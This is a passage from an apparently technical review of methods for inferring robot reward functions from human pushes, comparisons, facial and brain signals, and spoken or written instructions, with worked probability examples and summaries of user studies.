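The best-studied signal on physical robots, apart from demonstrations, is a push. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treated a push as information about the reward, where most controllers treat it as a disturbance. Their method works while the task is still under way:

1. The arm follows the best path ξ_R for its current reward weights θ, but gives way like a spring when somebody pushes it.
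2. The software bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push. The result, ξ_H, is its guess at the path the person wanted.
3. It adds up each feature along both paths, written Φ, and changes the weights: θ_new = θ_old + α[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]
4. It plans a new path for the new weights, and the arm follows that one.

The number α sets the step size. If α is 0.5 and the bent path scores 0.6 higher on clearance from the laptop, the weight on clearance rises by 0.3. The rule approximates the Boltzmann model, assuming that people push towards paths with a higher return but depart from the plan no more than they need to.

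Bajcsy and colleagues tested this on a JACO2, an arm with seven joints, with ten people from the Berkeley university community, all with technical backgrounds. The arm carried a cup in three 15-second tasks and began each with a wrong reward, so that it tilted the cup, lifted it too high or carried it over a laptop. For comparison, participants used a version that gave way to pushes but then returned to its original path. With the learning version, they pushed less hard and for less time, and the cup's path was closer to the intended one. They rated how well the robot understood what they wanted on a seven-point scale, giving the learning version 5.1 and the other 1.7. They didn't find the learning version more predictable, and one participant said that "sometimes it would seem to fall into another mode".

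This is a real result on a physical arm, but the inference was easy. The reward in each task had only two features, speed and the one that needed correcting, so a push could hardly be misread. The experimenters also chose the "true" reward and showed participants the path they wanted. This gave them a standard for scoring the results, but it meant that participants were following instructions rather than expressing their own preferences. The comparison was also with a version of the arm that could not learn at all, which is a weak baseline.

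### One feature at a time

Pushes become harder to interpret when there are more features. Suppose a push raises clearance by 0.6 but also tips the mug, lowering its "upright" score by 0.2. With α at 0.5, the rule above lowers the weight on keeping the mug upright by 0.1, though the person didn't intend that change. A stricter rule updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, which here is clearance.

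Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) compared the two rules in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, first with two kinds of simulated person and then with twelve real people on the same type of arm.

| Who corrected the arm | Updating one feature at a time, compared with updating all |
|---|---|
| Simulated person who corrects perfectly | No difference |
| Simulated person with random errors who also tends to pull the cup towards themselves | Corrections in 3.56 time steps on average instead of 5.24 |
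| Twelve people, with only the cup's height to correct | Better on the cup's angle, worse on its height |
| Twelve people, with height and angle to correct | A more accurate reward |

Simulations with a perfect person gave no reason to prefer the stricter rule. Simulations with a clumsy person were a better guide, but they suggested that people would need to correct the arm about a third less often under the stricter rule, and the real participants showed no significant difference in how long or how hard they pushed. Twelve participants may be too few to detect a moderate reduction. The stricter rule did cause fewer weight changes in the wrong direction, and participants felt they had less to undo, but they knew which rule they were working with, which may have influenced their answers.

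Both rules treat each push as separate evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) argues that successive pushes are connected, and that learning from them separately misses information. Somebody who needs three pushes to move the arm clear of the laptop has expressed only one preference. If each push carried as much evidence as the detour at β = 1, software that counted the three pushes separately would assign that preference a probability of 99.8%, when the person's behaviour might justify only 88%.

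### When people don't push

Some methods also learn from the absence of a push, treating it as approval. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this and two related assumptions with 60 people and a physical Kinova arm. Each participant supervised 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes. Without corrections, the arm would have succeeded in 25% of attempts for half the participants and 75% for the others. Its movements were direct, exaggerated to reveal the target early, or misleading. The experimenters told participants that the arm was learning from them, but it was following a script.

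People who supervised the poor arm tended to withhold corrections it needed, while those who supervised the good arm were more likely to correct movements that would have succeeded. Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite, expecting people to trust the good arm too much and the poor one too little. Corrections that took more physical effort tended to be more precise, as is commonly assumed.

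Suppose the software starts with a 50% chance that a movement is wrong, and assumes that people push in response to 95% of wrong movements and 5% of right ones. If nobody pushes, the software lowers the chance of an error to 5%. But if people actually let 40% of wrong movements pass, the chance should be about 30%. A robot that is still learning resembles the poor arm, so people may correct it least reliably during the stage when it most needs correction.

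### Choosing between two motions

In a comparison, the robot shows two trajectories and the person picks one, so the Boltzmann model includes only two options. Preferring the long way round to the straight path provides exactly as much evidence as the detour did. Preferring the long way round to the path past the edge is weaker evidence, and even at β = 1 it raises the probability of "avoid the laptop" only to 73%. If two motions differ in return by 0.1, a person with β = 1 picks the better one 52% of the time, so the answer provides almost no evidence.

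The choice of pairs therefore matters a lot. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) cites work by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues (2017) that selects pairs to reduce uncertainty about the reward. A simulated person answers with the same β however many questions it is asked, but a real person may get bored, overlook a small difference or dislike both motions, and the model doesn't allow "neither" as an answer.

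People don't need to be skilled with the robot arm to compare its motions. They can judge hypothetical motions on a screen, so a study with real people may still involve no physical robot. Comparisons also combine well with demonstrations in principle, but *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) points out that existing methods for combining them either need prior information about the tasks a person might have in mind, as in work by Bıyık and colleagues (2021), or use RL to find the best trajectory. Both approaches are inconvenient when a robot has to learn while someone is holding its arm.

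### Faces and glances

People also react without meaning to teach. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tried to learn rewards from facial expressions. A smile can express satisfaction or frustration, so they estimated what each expression means from data rather than specifying it themselves.

Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. Participants' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so they had a reason to care about its rewards. Software extracted head movements and facial muscle activity from video of their faces, and a neural network learned to predict from these which reward the taxi had just received. For a new recording, Bayes' rule was used to combine the network's predictions into a probability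 for each possible ranking of the three objects.

The rankings beat chance on recordings the team had set aside, but faces are hard to read. Six of the researchers tried the task, watching the participants' faces alongside a version of the game that hid what the objects were. They averaged 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, and only one did significantly better than chance.

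Cui and colleagues then ran the system live with ten new people, updating the taxi's behaviour while the participants watched. The taxi earned more than a random policy in nine sessions, and in seven the software's final estimate of the most likely ranking led to the best behaviour.

Only the last test used a physical robot. In it, 14 of the original participants watched an arm that was supposed to sort cans into a recycling bin. The arm played back eight preset motions and did not respond to their facial expressions. When the researchers averaged the network's scores over all viewers, the resulting ranking of the motions had a correlation of 0.70 with the correct ranking. That average drew on about a dozen viewers per motion, while a robot in a kitchen might have one. The participants also sat in a quiet room with nothing else to look at, whereas someone cooking dinner may frown at something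 other than the robot.

Cui and colleagues suggest adding gaze. A glance at the laptop as the mug approaches is evidence that the laptop matters, but it doesn't show whether the person wants the mug nearer or further away, and the person may have looked only because an email arrived. Gaze would probably help most when combined with another signal, for instance by indicating which feature a push was meant to correct.

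### Brain signals

When people notice an error, scalp electrodes can detect a characteristic change in voltage a fraction of a second later. Producing this signal takes no deliberate action, so it could help people who cannot push a robot arm or hold a joystick.

*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) used decoded neural responses as the reward for training a simulated Kinova arm to move objects past obstacles. The resulting policy clearly outperformed one trained on a sparse reward and came close to one trained on a detailed reward. The experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on a physical arm or with a user who moves around.

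Errors would be rare in daily use, so false alarms could outnumber correct ones. Suppose a decoder detects 75% of real errors and raises a false alarm at 25% of other moments. If the robot errs in one moment out of ten, only a quarter of the alarms are correct. The software can still learn from them if it knows both rates, but it needs many repetitions. If it simply treated every alarm as an error, it would mostly punish good behaviour.

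### Awkward controls, different people, changing wants

Demonstrations from real people can reflect the limits of the controls as well as the person's preferences. A joystick with two axes cannot move all the joints of an arm at once, so an operator may move the mug sideways first and then forwards. The recorded path has a corner in it and happens to stay well away from the laptop. Software that treats every path as possible for the operator will infer a preference for both the corner and the distance. The same error occurred with the chair that blocked the straight path, except that here the controls remove the options. Guiding the arm by hand avoids the joystick, but the person must then keep the mug level, low and clear of the laptop while moving a heavy machine.

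People also differ in how carefully they demonstrate. Suppose two people want the same thing, but one with β = 1 takes the long way round and the other with β = 0.25 goes straight across. If the software uses the same β for both, the two trips cancel out and the probability of "avoid the laptop" stays at 50%. With the correct values, the first trip counts for more and the probability is 82%. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) have proposed an IRL method that estimates each demonstrator's expertise. Learning is harder if the two people want different things, because an average of their rewards may suit neither.

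Most methods also assume that what a person wants stays the same during a task. Losey and colleagues acknowledge that objectives can change from task to task and even from day to day, but their model keeps them constant within a task. Suppose a person takes the long way round twice, which raises the probability of "avoid the laptop" to 98%. Then a visitor is waiting, and the person wants the mug delivered by the shortest path. Two straight trips lower the probability only to 50%, and a third lowers it to 12%. A robot that gives old evidence less weight can adapt faster, but it will also forget preferences that haven't changed.

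### Learning how people behave

One remedy is to watch people do a task whose goal is already known. Suppose researchers ask someone to keep the mug as far from the laptop as possible, and in ten trips that person takes the long way five times, passes the edge three times and goes straight across twice. The average return is 1.3, which the Boltzmann model predicts when β is just under 0.5. The software can then use this β when the same person demonstrates a task with an unknown goal. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) lists several earlier methods that use known rewards to estimate a person's β or their mistaken beliefs about how the machine moves.

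Their own method drops the model of the person altogether. It starts from a dataset of tasks, each with some recorded behaviour and a set of states with known rewards. One network f compresses the behaviour into a description of the task. A second network g takes that description and a state s, and predicts the reward. Training minimises the average of

[g(s, f(τ₁, …, τ_N)) − r(s)]²

where τ₁ … τ_N are the recorded trajectories and r(s) is the known reward. The behaviour doesn't have to be any good. If people always point at a spot to the left of their target, the network can learn to look to the right.

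Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the prediction approaches the average of the rewards that could explain the behaviour, weighted by their probability. Because returns are sums of rewards, a policy that maximises this average also has the highest expected return given the evidence. The no-free-lunch argument about preferences and mistakes doesn't apply here, because the known rewards in the training data show which behaviour was a mistake.

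They tested the method in simulated robot tasks with deliberately bad demonstrators. One kind only reached towards the goal and never picked up the object. A policy trained on the inferred reward still scored 0.82, on a scale from 0 (no progress) to 1 (the object brought all the way to the goal). Training on the true reward gave 0.90, and none of the standard imitation methods scored above 0. The method scored 0.78 with another kind of demonstrator, which circled around a point that was not the goal.

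But all these demonstrators were scripts, and the experiments used no physical robot. By default, the training set had 1,280 tasks with 100 demonstrations each. At 20 seconds per demonstration, people would need about 710 hours to record them all. With 80 tasks, the score for the circling demonstrators fell to 0.50, and to 0.02 when there were also fewer labelled states. The learned rewards could also be wrong in states that the labels didn't cover, and policies sometimes exploited these errors.

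The guarantee holds only if people behave the same way when the robot is in use as they did in training. A script always does, but Wang and colleagues found that people change how they correct a robot depending on how good it seems. EMPATHIC tested the same idea on a small scale with real people, and its modest accuracy may better indicate what to expect when the signals come from real people.

### A correction that no known feature explains

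Sometimes the software has no way to represent what the person wants. Suppose someone takes the path past the edge ten times out of ten to avoid a laptop on one side and a sleeping cat on the other, but the software's two rewards don't account for cats. Neither reward makes the edge the best path, and at β = 1 both give it a probability of 0.24. The fit improves as β falls and is best at β = 0, where the choice is random and the edge has a probability of one third.

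A best-fitting β of 0 suggests that the person either chooses at random or cares about something that isn't on the list. Ten identical trips make the first explanation very unlikely, since random choice would produce them once in about 59,000 attempts. The robot should then keep its weights unchanged and ask for help. Merker and colleagues cite a method by Bobu and colleagues (2020) that estimates β together with the reward weights and measures how badly the available rewards fit a person's demonstrations or pushes. This measure can reveal that a feature is missing, but a person still has to identify the missing feature, which here is the cat.

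### Asking about the right feature

Merker and colleagues address a related problem, in which the feature is on the list but the demonstrator paid it little attention. They give each feature its own β:

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

Here φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i along trajectory τ, and θᵢ is its weight in the reward. If β for distance from the laptop is 0, the weight on that distance drops out of the formula, so the demonstrations contain no information about it. Ordinary IRL would instead infer that the person doesn't care about the distance.

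The method measures how much each feature varies across demonstrations. If the mug is level in every demonstration but its distance from the laptop ranges from 5 to 40 centimetres, the person was probably not attending to the distance. A language model first removes features that a typical person would consider irrelevant. The robot then says it is uncertain about the laptop and requests more demonstrations. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it gives the feature it named a high β and the others a low β. It does the reverse for the original demonstrations.

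In simulation, this method recovered the reward faster than asking about random features, and it performed nearly as well as a version that was always given the feature the demonstrator had neglected. The simulated people followed the learner's own model, with β either high or exactly 0 for each feature.

In the study with real people, twelve participants guided a physical Franka arm by hand. Some requests for demonstrations came with an explanation that named the uncertain feature, some followed an attempt by the robot, and some came with no guidance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learned reward improved by 0.021 after an explanation, but worsened by 0.016 after the robot's attempt and by 0.018 without guidance.

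Most of that small gain came from the change in β. When the software weighted all features equally, the demonstrations that followed an explanation also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When it used the special weighting for every type of request, the types no longer differed significantly. The explanations did affect what people demonstrated, since participants mostly concentrated on the named feature and became less consistent on the others. After watching the robot's attempt, they often misjudged which feature was the problem.

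The explanation always named the correct feature because the experimenters had chosen it. The study shows that people can respond usefully to a good question, but it didn't test whether the software can find that question from real people's demonstrations. Explanations also didn't significantly reduce participants' reported workload. Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred to see the robot's attempt, and two preferred no guidance. Some who preferred the attempt said it was easier to repair a motion they had just seen.

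## How can instructions and demonstrations be combined on a robot?

A person who shows a robot how to carry a mug around a laptop can also say what they are avoiding, and one short remark may resolve an ambiguity that ten more demonstrations would not. The robot can treat "keep the mug away from the laptop" as a command that applies only to the current trip, or as evidence of a wider preference that also applies to later trips and perhaps to other objects, such as a phone left on the desk.

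Research on instruction following has mostly treated sentences as commands. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) describes many earlier methods that interpret each sentence only in the situation where somebody said it.

### A reward that takes a command as input

Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) argued in *From Language to Goals* that a command carries over to a new home better as a reward than as a policy. For "go to the fruit bowl", the reward could be little more than a fruit-bowl detector, which works in any house, while a policy has to produce a different route in each one.

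Fu and colleagues trained one neural network for all commands. It takes the words of a command and four small images of the robot's surroundings, with every pixel labelled by object type, and outputs a reward. The training data came from simulated houses, where software generated commands such as "move the cup to the bed" from a fixed grammar and computed ten optimal demonstrations for each task. They had a full map of every training house, so they could solve each round of maximum causal entropy IRL exactly, but the finished reward doesn't need a map.

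The figures below are success rates in percent.

| | New tasks in familiar houses | Tasks in new houses |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| Learned reward, exact planning | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Learned reward, policy found by RL | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| Learned reward, RL with potential shaping | 14.1 | 14.9 |
| Reward fitted to the true scores, exact planning | 74.1 | 65.7 |
| Reward fitted to the true scores, RL with potential shaping | 58.9 | 57.5 |

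With exact planning, the learned reward clearly beat cloning. But a robot in an unmapped house cannot plan exactly, and when it had to learn its policy by RL instead, success in new houses fell from 36.4% to 8.0%. This is partly because a robot that explores at random almost never reaches the goal. Potential shaping, which Fu and colleagues computed from the map, largely solved this problem for a reward fitted to the true scores, but it helped the IRL reward much less. They suspect that small random variations in the IRL reward mislead a learner that hasn't found the goal yet. The demonstrations don't correct these variations because the variations don't change the best route.

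In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, Zhou and Small (2020) used adversarial IRL instead of exact planning, and trained on extra goals that a network generated for existing trajectories. They reported a large gain over earlier methods on Room-2-Room, a dataset for following written instructions from images. In both projects, the words specify a goal, and the learner gets no further information from the person's phrasing.

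### What the choice of words reveals

Suppose a customer points to an expensive JetBlue flight and says "I'd like the JetBlue flight". The choice of flight alone could mean that they like JetBlue, expensive flights, or both. But they described the flight by its airline when they could have said "the expensive one", so they probably care about the airline. They may still prefer cheap flights when the airline is the same.

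Lin and colleagues turned this into a model of the speaker. It gives the probability of an utterance u from a person with reward weights θ who is looking at a set of options M:

P(u | θ, M) = α P_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) P_reward(u | θ)

P_action is high for words that would make a listener pick the best available option, and P_reward is high for words that describe the person's general preferences. α sets the balance between the two, and Lin and colleagues used 0.5. Bayes' rule is then used to infer the weights from the words.

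They tested it on a flight-booking game played by pairs of crowdworkers, who produced 2,568 utterances. One player received preferences over eight flight features and described the flight they wanted. The other player, the listener, had to choose that flight and then choose again from new sets of flights. The software then took the listener's role and was scored on how often the preference weights it inferred picked the right flight from three new ones. Guessing would score 33%.

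| What the software learns from | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Only the flight that the words refer to | 52.8% |
| Only the words as a description of preferences | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |
| For comparison: three of the eight weights known exactly | 60.2% |

Using both sources was only 1.3 points better than using the description alone, though the gain is statistically significant. The two sources are useful at different times, because people mention their strongest preferences early and then tend to repeat them, while each new choice of flight gives some information about all eight features. The test favoured clear speakers, because it used the 91 games in which the players had scored highest. It was also run on flight-booking software rather than a robot.

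### Adding up a detour and a sentence

A demonstration on a robot can replace the choice of flight. If the words and the movement each depend only on what the person wants, Bayes' rule combines them by multiplication:

belief ∝ prior × P(demonstration | preference) × P(words | preference)

Suppose someone lifts the mug in a high arc over the desk and says "careful with the screen". They might be protecting the laptop, the table or a person sitting nearby. The arc moves the mug away from both the laptop and the tabletop, so it is equally consistent with protecting either one.

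| What the person wants to protect | Prior | Likelihood of the demonstration | Likelihood of the words | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 91% |
| Table | 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8% |
| Person | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2% |

The demonstration alone would give 44%, 44% and 11%, and the words alone would give 86%, 7% and 7%. More arcs of the same kind would rule out the person but would never tell the laptop from the table, which one sentence does at once.

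Multiplying the likelihoods of the instruction and the demonstration gives the wrong result if the words depend on the movement. For example, someone who has just shown an obvious detour may say only "like that", which adds almost nothing, or may mention only what the movement left unclear.

The likelihood of the words is hard to compute in practice, because people can phrase the same wish in countless ways. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) estimates it with a large language model. The paper's system, CLIPS, assumes that the person has a plan for both themselves and the robot, and mentions a few important steps of it. For each possible goal, CLIPS computes such a plan, lists the commands that would summarise it, and uses the language model to estimate how likely the person's sentence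 is given each command. It multiplies the result by the probability of the person's own movements under that plan, using the Boltzmann model.

In one puzzle used to test CLIPS, a person asks "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys. CLIPS looks for a goal that explains both the request and the person's movements so far, then fetches the key that opens the way to that goal, whereas a system that took the request literally might fetch any of the three. If several goals remain possible, CLIPS picks the action with the lowest expected cost across them.

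Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also describe an error that any robot that learns while it helps could make. If the robot has stood still so far, and its software treats both partners' actions as evidence about the shared plan, it will infer that the person's goal requires no help. CLIPS avoids this by updating only on the person's actions.

CLIPS was more accurate and more helpful than GPT-4V, literal instruction following, or inference from actions alone, and its judgements correlated strongly with those of human raters. The tests took place in a grid world and a household simulator, with lists of possible goals short enough for the software to check every goal. Checking every option would not be possible for a continuous range of reward weights.

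### Masked IRL

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses language more narrowly, to decide what the reward should ignore. In its task, which is close to the mug example, a Franka arm hands over a coffee mug in a scene with a table, a laptop and a person. Nineteen numbers describe each state: three for the gripper's position, nine for its rotation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table.

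For each demonstration and its instruction, a language model (GPT-4o) marks every one of these numbers as relevant or irrelevant. "Stay away from the laptop" should leave only the positions of the gripper and the laptop marked as relevant. A neural network then learns the reward r(s | ℓ) of a state s under the instruction ℓ. It trains on the usual maximum-entropy loss plus a penalty:

L_mask = Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

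Here mⱼ is 1 if the language model marked the jth number in the state as relevant and 0 if not, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state with random noise added to that number. The penalty grows when noise in an irrelevant number changes the reward.

The lamp stood beside the laptop in every demonstration, so a reward that splits its weight between the two objects fits the demonstrations as well as one that puts all the weight on the laptop. When the lamp is marked as irrelevant, splitting the weight incurs a penalty, because moving the lamp changes the reward. The robot therefore learns to put all the weight on the laptop, and it avoids the laptop just as strongly after somebody takes the lamp away.

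A simpler method is to set the irrelevant numbers to zero before they enter the network. Hwang and colleagues found that this worked well with perfect masks but poorly with masks from the language model, probably because a wrong mark permanently deletes information. With a penalty, the network can still use a wrongly marked number if the demonstrations provide enough evidence that it matters.

The simulated preferences in Masked IRL combined five features: the mug's orientation and its distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. A preference could favour, oppose or ignore each feature, giving 242 combinations. The main measure was the *win rate*, the share of trajectory pairs in which the learned reward scores the better one higher. A version of the method from Fu and colleagues needed 4.7 times as much data on average to match Masked IRL's win rate. Both used the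 same network, so the difference comes from the masks. But the demonstrations were computer-generated, and the instructions described the simulated preferences.

### Stay away from what?

People often leave out part of an instruction. They say "stay away" without naming the object, or "table" without saying whether the robot should be near or far from it. Masked IRL handles this by giving a second language model, GPT-5, the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the demonstration's start and end points. It then asks GPT-5 to explain the difference between the two paths.

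For example, suppose the shortest path passes 5 centimetres from the laptop and the demonstration passes 35 centimetres from it, while the distance to the person hardly changes. "Stay away" then probably means "stay away from the laptop". The demonstration is compared with the shortest path because the arm would have taken that path if the person had no particular wish. The Boltzmann model also compares the demonstration with other options, but here there is only one alternative.

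Hwang and colleagues tested this on six simple preferences, each involving one object and one direction. The language model could give several readings, and its answer counted as correct if any of them matched the intended instruction. It was correct 76.4% of the time and usually gave only one reading, with an average of 1.12.

| Instruction given to the mask model | Share of marked numbers that were relevant | Share of relevant numbers that it marked |
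|---|---|---|
| Clear | 79% | 100% |
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Vague, then clarified | 71% | 88% |

Clarifying an instruction mostly helps the model exclude irrelevant details, but it also makes the model slightly more likely to miss a relevant one, presumably because a wrong guess about the object focuses the mask on the wrong thing. For preferences that the reward had not been trained on, masks with clarified instructions still gave a win rate 21.4% higher than the unmasked baseline with vague instructions. That comparison used the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, so a typical round would probably give a slightly smaller gain.

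### What happened on the real arm

Two experts then guided a physical Franka arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations. They covered 50 preferences, with 12 object arrangements per preference and two demonstrations per arrangement. At 20 seconds per demonstration, that is nearly seven hours of moving the arm, not counting the time to rearrange the desk.

Hwang and colleagues tested the learned rewards on preferences left out of training. They measured *regret*, the gap in true reward between the trajectory selected using a learned reward and the best one available. Regret was 44.8% lower than the unmasked baseline with masks made by the language model, and 59.4% lower with perfect masks. The difference suggests that mistakes in the language model's masks noticeably reduced the benefit.

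The test used recorded data, although the recordings came from a real arm. The learned reward chose among trajectories that people had already demonstrated, all of them presumably sensible. A planner that searches freely could find paths that no person would demonstrate, and a flaw in the reward would matter more there. The software also received the exact positions of the person, laptop and table among its 19 input numbers. In a kitchen, a vision system would have to supply these positions, and the list would have to include every object that somebody might care about. ReWiND and other progress reward models start from camera images instead.

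The experts were also demonstrating assigned preferences, not their own.

### Objects the robot has never seen

Someone who shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class would expect it to pack modelling clay the following week. But a reward based on the distance between the paintbrush and the bag doesn't depend on where the clay is. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) keeps the learned reward unchanged and translates the new scene into the old one.

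A language model first compares the demonstrations with paths the person did not prefer and outputs a sentence describing their purpose, such as "pack art supplies". When the robot meets a new object, such as clay, the model determines whether it serves that purpose. If it does, the software treats the clay as the paintbrush from the demonstrations and computes the reward as before. If not, the object counts as a distractor. Matching objects by appearance would have linked the paintbrush to a scrubbing brush, and matching them by the similarity of their names would have linked it to a toothbrush.

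In four simulated tasks with more than 50 unseen objects, GIFT's win rate was about 7% better than the next-best method's on the two simpler tasks and 20% better on the harder ones. In the physical test, as with Masked IRL, the software used the reward to choose from small sets of trajectories that a Franka arm could carry out, each with a different object. It favoured packing the clay and putting an iPhone away with the valuables. The language model wrote its own description of what the demonstrations were for, so nobody gave the robot an instruction.

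*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) also uses no instruction. A vision-language model takes one to three demonstrations and proposes explanations as short programs, such as one that puts the utensils in a pot upright and in order of size. A planner scores each program by how sensible the demonstrations would have been if it described the goal. The model uses the scores to propose better programs, and the robot runs the best one in a new scene.

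This raised the success rate on a real Franka arm by 34 percentage points with one demonstration and 28 with three, compared with asking a vision-language model to plan directly. The planner can only pick up, move and place objects, and it learns goals and constraints instead of a numerical reward.

Both methods use the language model mainly for the prior in the formula for combining evidence. The model supplies general knowledge about what people are likely to want, which helps even when the person says nothing.

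### Corrections in words

After watching the robot, a person may say "move farther from the stove". Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, learn a reward from such remarks. They first train two networks on pairs of trajectories, each pair with a description of how the two differ. One network turns a trajectory into a list of numbers φ, and the other turns a remark into a list ψ, so that adding ψ to φ gives roughly the list for the trajectory the person asked for. In two simulators, the networks matched remarks to the right direction of change 83 to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

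The reward r then learns from each remark by the Boltzmann model for comparisons:

P(the change is an improvement) = exp r(φ + ψ) / [exp r(φ + ψ) + exp r(φ)]

The method also learns from what the person didn't say. Someone who mentions the stove could have asked for more speed instead, so the stove probably matters more to them. The method treats this as a preference for φ + ψ over the result of each other remark they could have made. A choice between two trajectories gives at most one bit of information, while a choice among eight equally likely remarks gives three bits.

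Yang and colleagues also tried treating each remark as a command to change the latest trajectory. In simulation, this improved the robot's movements but never made them optimal, because the robot did not retain earlier remarks and could alternate between fairly good paths. Learning a reward uses the whole history, which is a practical reason for treating remarks as evidence.

In a study where people gave feedback to a real robot, participants rated learning from remarks 23.9% higher than learning from choices between trajectories, and it took 11.3% less time.

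A comment can also clarify a push that changes several features at once. *QuickLAP* (2025) uses a spoken or written comment to decide which feature the person meant to change. In its driving simulation, steering away from a traffic cone also takes the car out of the centre of its lane, and a comment about the cone shows that the person wasn't trying to change the car's lane position. A version that learned from language alone was nearly as accurate as the full method but less consistent across environments. Including the pushes helps most when the language is unreliable.

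### Editing the list of features

Yang and colleagues adjust how much each thing matters. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) deals with a robot that has the wrong list of things to care about. Its method, FLEX, uses corrections to edit the list and demonstrations to set the weights. After each correction, a language model makes up to three kinds of edit:

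- *Add* a missing feature, such as distance from the laptop, and write the code that computes it.
- *Generalise* a feature that is too narrow, for instance from laptops to all electronic devices.
- *Mask* a feature that doesn't matter, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

In simple grid worlds, behaviour was scored from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best). When a correction required all three edits, FLEX scored 0.99. A method that could only add features scored 0.69, one that only removed them from a long list scored 0.83, and a language model that rewrote the list in one step scored 0.78.

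In one of the test sequences, the robot behaves well at first even though its reward is wrong. It has learned to keep coffee away from a laptop, and because a phone lies in almost the same place, it avoids both. The person says "Good", but the robot's reward contains nothing about phones. The person's approval doesn't reveal this mistake, which appears only when somebody removes the laptop and the robot carries the coffee over the phone.

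Twelve people typed corrections to a simulated arm over five such stages. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the method that only adds features on task performance, understanding of intent and avoiding unwanted changes. The arm was simulated for safety because some of the competing methods moved it erratically. The researchers later combined the typed corrections with demonstrations experts had recorded on a physical Franka, and FLEX learned the intended reward from them. As in the earlier studies of pushing, the experimenters chose the preference and showed participants the desired movement.

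### Who spoke, and what the robot did

| Method | Source of the words | Part played by a physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | A fixed grammar | None |
| Lin and colleagues | Crowdworkers with assigned preferences | None |
| CLIPS | Instructions in test puzzles | None |
| Masked IRL | Instructions matched to assigned preferences | Experts recorded demonstrations on it, and the reward chose among recordings |
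| GIFT | No instructions | The reward scored a few trajectories it could carry out |
| Rational Inverse Reasoning | No instructions | Carried out the inferred task in new scenes |
| Yang and colleagues | People in a study | Moved while people commented |
| FLEX | Twelve people, typing | Experts recorded demonstrations on it |

Only the study by Yang and colleagues used both real speakers and a real robot, and its robot learned from remarks without demonstrations. None of these projects had the same person show a physical robot a task, tell it what they themselves wanted, and then watch it act on both. The FLEX paper lists such a study, with corrections given to a physical robot as it learns, as future work.

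### What people leave out, and what the language model fills in

An object missing from the instruction is hardest to infer when the demonstration is also ambiguous. If the person lifts the mug in a high arc and says only "stay away", the words are equally likely whether they mean the laptop, the table or the person nearby. The robot's beliefs stay at 44%, 44% and 11%, and reasoning about the shortest path cannot improve them. The robot should ask what the person means, but a system that returns an average of 1.12 interpretations will rarely detect the ambiguity. GIFT has the same weakness because it neither estimates its confidence nor abstains when it is unsure.

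People also leave out limits that seem too obvious to mention. Somebody who says "stay away from the laptop" still wants the coffee to stay in the mug. They held the mug level in every demonstration, so ordinary IRL has a chance to learn this. But a mask that follows the instruction closely marks the gripper's rotation as irrelevant, and the penalty then trains the reward to ignore tilt. The mask removes a real preference in the same way that it removes the lamp. The experiments with Masked IRL could not reveal this problem, because the simulated people had no preference about the mug's orientation unless they mentioned it. One remedy would be to apply masks only to the stated wish and keep a separate set of standing requirements that no instruction can switch off.

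The language model's general knowledge causes a different problem when the user is unusual. Suppose the laptop is broken and the person is worried about heat marks on an antique table. The person says "careful with that", and the language model gives these words a likelihood of 0.6 if the person means the laptop and 0.05 if the person means the table, which favours the laptop by 12 to 1. The person then gives demonstrations that pass close to the laptop but stay high above the table, each of which favours the table by 4 to 1. After one demonstration, the robot still assigns a 75% probability that the person meant the laptop. This falls to 43% after two demonstrations and 16% after three.

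Needing three demonstrations is tolerable. But if the language model had rated the words at 0.001 for the table, four demonstrations would still leave the laptop at 70%, and with a rating of 0, no number of demonstrations would change the robot's conclusion. The FLEX paper reports that its language model handles widely held preferences easily but fails on personal or counterintuitive ones. These are the preferences a robot most needs to learn from the user, since it could guess the common ones without any demonstration.

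## Can rewards be inferred for software agents that follow instructions?

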